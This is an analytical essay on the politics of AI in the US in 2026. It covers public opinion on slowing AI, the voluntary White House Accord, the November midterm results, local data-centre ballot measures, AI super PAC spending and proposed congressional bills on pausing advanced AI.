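CBS found that most Americans wanted AI to slow down but also thought the US must develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead of the rest of the world, they chose safety by about three to one. Both findings can be true of the same people. They would like slower development and a US lead, but most say they would give up the lead if they couldn't have both. Depending on which poll it cited, a government could claim public support for almost opposite policies.

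Amodei wants both as well. He would slow the labs while denying China advanced chips. An opinion article, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, examines this combination with the help of a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players in a race. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how costly it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

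| Situation | What the players do or want |
| --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the one behind sprints to catch up |

The article places Amodei's plan in the Subversion case because he assumes that China would keep going and wants export controls to stop it from catching up. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve that. The article criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

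If the model is roughly right, an American majority can achieve only so much by asking for a slowdown, because US voters can instruct only one of the players. A bigger prize also makes any agreement harder to justify. When President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", he was in effect setting the model's prize at its maximum. China did not welcome Amodei's plan either. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper quoted by Alberto, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

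Verification is harder still. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would help at the companies that let them in, but a treaty would need access to China's companies too.

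### The White House Accord

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's essay within two days of its publication. Within three days, Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Congress could not answer him quickly because the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

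On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists six company signatories: Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). Others attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

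The accord fits on one page. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it asks each company to take four measures:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

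The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The measures are voluntary for now and carry no penalties, though according to the text it may later make sense to turn them into law. The accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they should apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third measure by choosing its own auditor and having it apply standards that the companies wrote together.

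Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and almost like a constitution. A constitution normally limits those who hold power and draws its authority from the people they govern. The companies accepted the accord's limits voluntarily, and Trump posted the text on his social network after the meeting, when they had already agreed to it. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the public had no input. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, more accurately called the accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

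The accord's strongest feature is the outside audit. Even an auditor appointed by the company might find problems that insiders had overlooked or preferred not to see. People told CBS that companies and the government should share responsibility, and the accord partly matches that view. But they also tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

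None of the accord's four measures concerns the pace of development, although the accord was supposed to address the warnings insiders had raised about it all summer. The July signatories had asked for a means of controlling the pace, Amodei had asked for limits on it, and 55% of Americans had said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that slowing down would be good. A company could comply with the whole accord and still automate its research as fast as it liked. People can disagree about whether that is wise.

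On the same day, Trump made the subject harder to discuss. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order applies to the federal government where the law allows and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. In federal usage, the term for something that doesn't yet exist may now cover existing software such as spam filters, and a voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably wonder whether she will lose her chatbot.

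### How much say the public gained

Two weeks after the accord, ABC's pollsters found that about two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The same share of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling the technology. An elected president may act against the majority, but neither he nor the six executives can cite public support for leaving safety to the companies.

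The warnings did reach Congress, whose members voters can remove. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. A vote on the bill would let elected representatives decide whether such systems should be built at all, the question that Lazar and Pascal wanted the public to decide first. The bill may go further than most voters want, since few people told CBS they would stop AI completely, but the poll doesn't show how many would accept a temporary pause.

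In November, Amodei moved from favouring commitments by companies towards favouring legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic had by then begun working. It would also set speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace the frontier more generally. Such a law, if Congress passed it, would be much closer to a mandate than the accord is, because it would bind companies that never volunteered and a later Congress could tighten it.

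There is little sign that public opinion brought this about. Amodei attributes it to the speed of AI's progress and the risks involved. He still holds that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company would therefore decide when the evidence was bad enough. Legislators who started from his outline would be debating how to pace AI after an unelected executive had already set aside the option of a pause. They are free to start elsewhere, as the Sanders bill does.

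The US also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could eventually help with the problem that the Leuven model identifies, because each government would learn more about what had gone wrong in the other's systems. Citizens would benefit only if their governments passed the information on.

The warnings of 2026 thus gave people more to learn about and more proposals to support, while the president and the companies decided how to respond. The public could change that most directly through the congressional election on 3 November. When Sanders answered Wang's post later that month, he addressed his demands for a pause and a ban to "the new Democratic majority".

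## The November 2026 US elections as a test of a mandate

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House of Representatives, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Voters gave clear instructions about data centres in the towns that voted on them, but hardly any about how fast labs should build more advanced AI, because no ballot measure and few candidates raised that question.

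### What the exit polls found

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, a total of 56%.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubted that AI had defined the election for many people. It cited a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

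These results are compatible because a person can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major. A voter who ranked a data centre near her home fourth, after prices, corruption and the war with Iran, could be in the 56% but not the 1%. AI probably mattered to many voters but decided the vote of very few.

NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the national figure of 56% includes people angry about their electricity bills as well as people who feared extinction. Campaigning on the subject had no obvious effect on the figure. It was 55% in Ohio and 57% in Texas, where winning Democrats had made data centres central to their campaigns, and 53% in Mississippi.

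### The votes on data centres

Ten states held local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other trackers count as many as 47 measures, probably because they disagree about which ones concern data centres. Ballotpedia's total of at least 50, which Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*, covers the whole year.

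The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that at least six places voted for outright bans. Many measures were narrower. The most common kind capped a data centre's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows conventional facilities but keeps out the largest ones. Some Maine communities paused construction for 180 days. A Kansas measure banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

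More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* quotes an organiser's account of one in Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Residents filled public meetings until a company withdrew its zoning request for a $900 million data centre, and then petitioned for a 25-megawatt cap. They had heard that 155 valid signatures would be enough, but after submitting 192 valid ones they learned that the city's charter required 212. They collected more just before the deadline, ended up with 229, and won the vote with more than 76%.

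Residents chose the question, worked with lawyers on the rule and voted on it, and companies have to obey the result. This is close to what Dahl meant by agenda control, and it gave people more power than the labs' consultations or the campaigners' polls did.

Few people voted on local moratoriums, though. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million people voted in each of the two previous midterms, so if turnout was similar, about one voter in 400 voted on such a measure. But views in these towns were probably not unusual, since 76% of respondents in NBC's national exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

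People's reasons for opposing data centres are mostly local. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Some people who mentioned water may also have been afraid of AI, since voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. Still, these answers are weak evidence that people voted for a 25-megawatt cap to slow AI research.

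The votes could slow AI anyway, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power. So far, though, they are more likely to move data centres elsewhere. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, although Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build abroad. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors. If enough communities refused data centres, they could slow AI nationally, and voters in Upper Sandusky would have helped to do so without being asked whether they wanted to.

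### Why a victory is weak evidence of a mandate

Winning politicians often claim that voters have endorsed their programme. Dahl rejected such claims in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990). He was writing about presidents, but his main argument applies equally to Congress. A ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why, so nobody can tell from the result alone which policies voters wanted. Surveys can supply some of the reasons, but then the evidence for the mandate comes from the surveys, not the election.

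Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people voted against the president. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters in its exit poll said that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration measures had gone too far and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. Just over half also had an unfavourable view of the Democrats. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the winning coalition as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

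Elections would be hard to interpret even if everyone voted on policy, because each person has one vote for a whole package of policies. The Ostrogorski paradox shows how far the result can depart from what the majority wants. In this example, five equally large groups of voters choose between two parties that disagree about AI, prices and war. Party X would let labs set the pace of AI, and party Y would limit it. Voters care equally about all three issues and choose the party they agree with on most of them. The table shows which party each group prefers on each issue.

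| Group | AI | Prices | War | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (20%) | X | X | X | X |
| B (20%) | X | X | X | X |
| C (20%) | X | Y | Y | Y |
| D (20%) | Y | X | Y | Y |
| E (20%) | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Total for X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Party Y wins by 60% to 40%, although on each issue 60% of voters prefer X. Y's leaders could therefore claim a mandate to limit the pace of AI when most voters wanted the opposite. Y would have won by the same margin if groups C, D and E had preferred it on every issue, so the result alone doesn't show whether most voters want Y's whole programme or a majority rejects each part of it.

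There is no sign that the Democrats' win in 2026 went against the majority's wishes on AI. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and they gave the Democrats an edge on the economy. But exit polls are the only evidence of this, and none seems to have asked how fast labs should develop AI.

Because candidates offer packages of policies, votes for them can also hide support for restrictions. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Their votes were therefore not evidence of support for Trump's policy on data centres. A vote on a single question avoids this problem, so Ohio's local measures are better evidence of what Ohioans think about data centres than its Senate race.

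### Candidates who ran on AI

A candidate who promises a specific policy and wins has a better claim to a mandate for it. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new data centres and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott. But Abbott had also announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for them, so voters who opposed data centres were partly deciding whom to believe. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party.

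Superintelligence played a much smaller part. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban it less than six weeks before the election, when nearly all the primaries were over. Sanders was still saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, was one winner who did talk about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency for AI, and called AI the most important issue heading into election day. He led by 7 points with about 97% of votes counted (Los Angeles Times, *El-Sayed says Michigan rejected ‘hateful, spiteful campaign’ after months of Republican attacks*, 2026).

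But AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race* describes a campaign built around universal health care, criticism of Israel and removing outside money from elections. About half of Michigan's Senate voters thought his views were too extreme, and every county in the state moved towards the Democrats. His victory is therefore weak evidence that Michigan wants to ban superintelligence, though it shows that a candidate can propose a ban in a swing state and still win.

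Other winners had more specific records on AI. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House. So did William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for a pause on AI development but campaigned mainly against local data centres.

### The money on both sides

Insiders helped pay for both sides of the political fight over AI, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Public First wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

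| Network | Spending reported by Bloomberg | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own figures | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled |

Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. This figure comes from an independent tracker and covers only spending on House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the difference.

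Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but in the general election it spent mostly on safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 38 + 4 = 42 victories out of 48 even if its money changes nothing. A group that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect eight or nine. These odds are invented, but they show that both networks could have records like these without having influenced a single voter. Measuring a network's influence would require comparing its candidates with similar candidates it didn't support.

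Contested races are more informative. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats were winning all over the country, so her loss doesn't show that the money hurt her.

The networks' biggest fight came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After the race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid strong opposition from OpenAI employees, though it is unclear how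 many objected.

Curi reports that the two networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI, so voters who saw them would often not have known that AI was at stake. She does not say how many ads mentioned it, and nobody seems to have published a count. But Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together did the same to Republicans.

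Ads that avoid AI weaken any mandate that depends on Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding. A voter persuaded by an ad about another issue helps choose who will regulate AI without learning where the candidates stand on it. The donors may not know either. Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting him.

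Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company and put more than $445 million into the election. About half of that went to Texas, where his side lost the races for governor and senator. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be true of general elections, where voters know the parties, but it is harder to judge in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates often agree on most issues.

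### How each side read the result

Democrats drew the broadest conclusions from the result. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Casar, who called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He wanted the new House majority to prioritize protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised tech executives many subpoenas. The exit polls easily justify an investigation, which needs less public support than a ban because Congress would only be asking for information.

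Some Republicans agreed that AI had hurt them but blamed the party's message. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. A Republican strategist who works with tech groups thought the party had failed to explain how its policies would help ordinary Americans. This reading leaves open whether the policies themselves should change. It also follows the deficit model in assuming that voters would have accepted data centres if someone had explained them better.

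The industry's networks both claimed success. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman said AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Most bills do need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but this limit on Congress is not evidence of what voters want.

Cato accepted the local votes as matters for those communities but objected when Sanders cited them in calling for a national ban on data centres. Cato is right that a town's vote about its own land can't authorise a ban in other towns. The same argument also works against the industry, because a state that welcomes data centres can't authorise a lab to take risks on behalf of everyone else. Cato's emphasis on the economy is also reasonable, but it doesn't show that voters are content with existing AI policy, since people who care most about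 prices can still want stricter rules for AI.

### What members of Congress have proposed since

The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". She is an original sponsor of Sanders and Casar's bill. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the pause in the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill lapses when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

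Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the other plans, several of which predate the election. These are the ones that bear most directly on the pace of AI:

- El-Sayed's framework would ban recursive self-improvement as well as superintelligence, and would create an independent safety agency.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.
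- The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This is more modest than a ban, but it would give Congress information about automated research that outsiders now get mostly when labs choose to share it. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet signed on to the changes. Members of both parties have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, while some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

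The Senate has moved faster on data centres. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from some of the costs data centres create. Senators of both parties had just seen voters reject data centres in nearly every local vote, but had no comparable vote on the pace of AI research to guide them.

Trump, who rejects new restrictions, could also veto any law on the pace of AI. Even if every Democrat voted to override his veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to join them. A president elected in 2024 could therefore block a Congress elected in 2026, and both could claim to speak for the public. The newer Congress has the better claim to represent what people now think about AI, because voters in 2024 could not have known about GPT-6 Astra or the attack on Hugging Face, but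 that doesn't settle what limits Congress should set.
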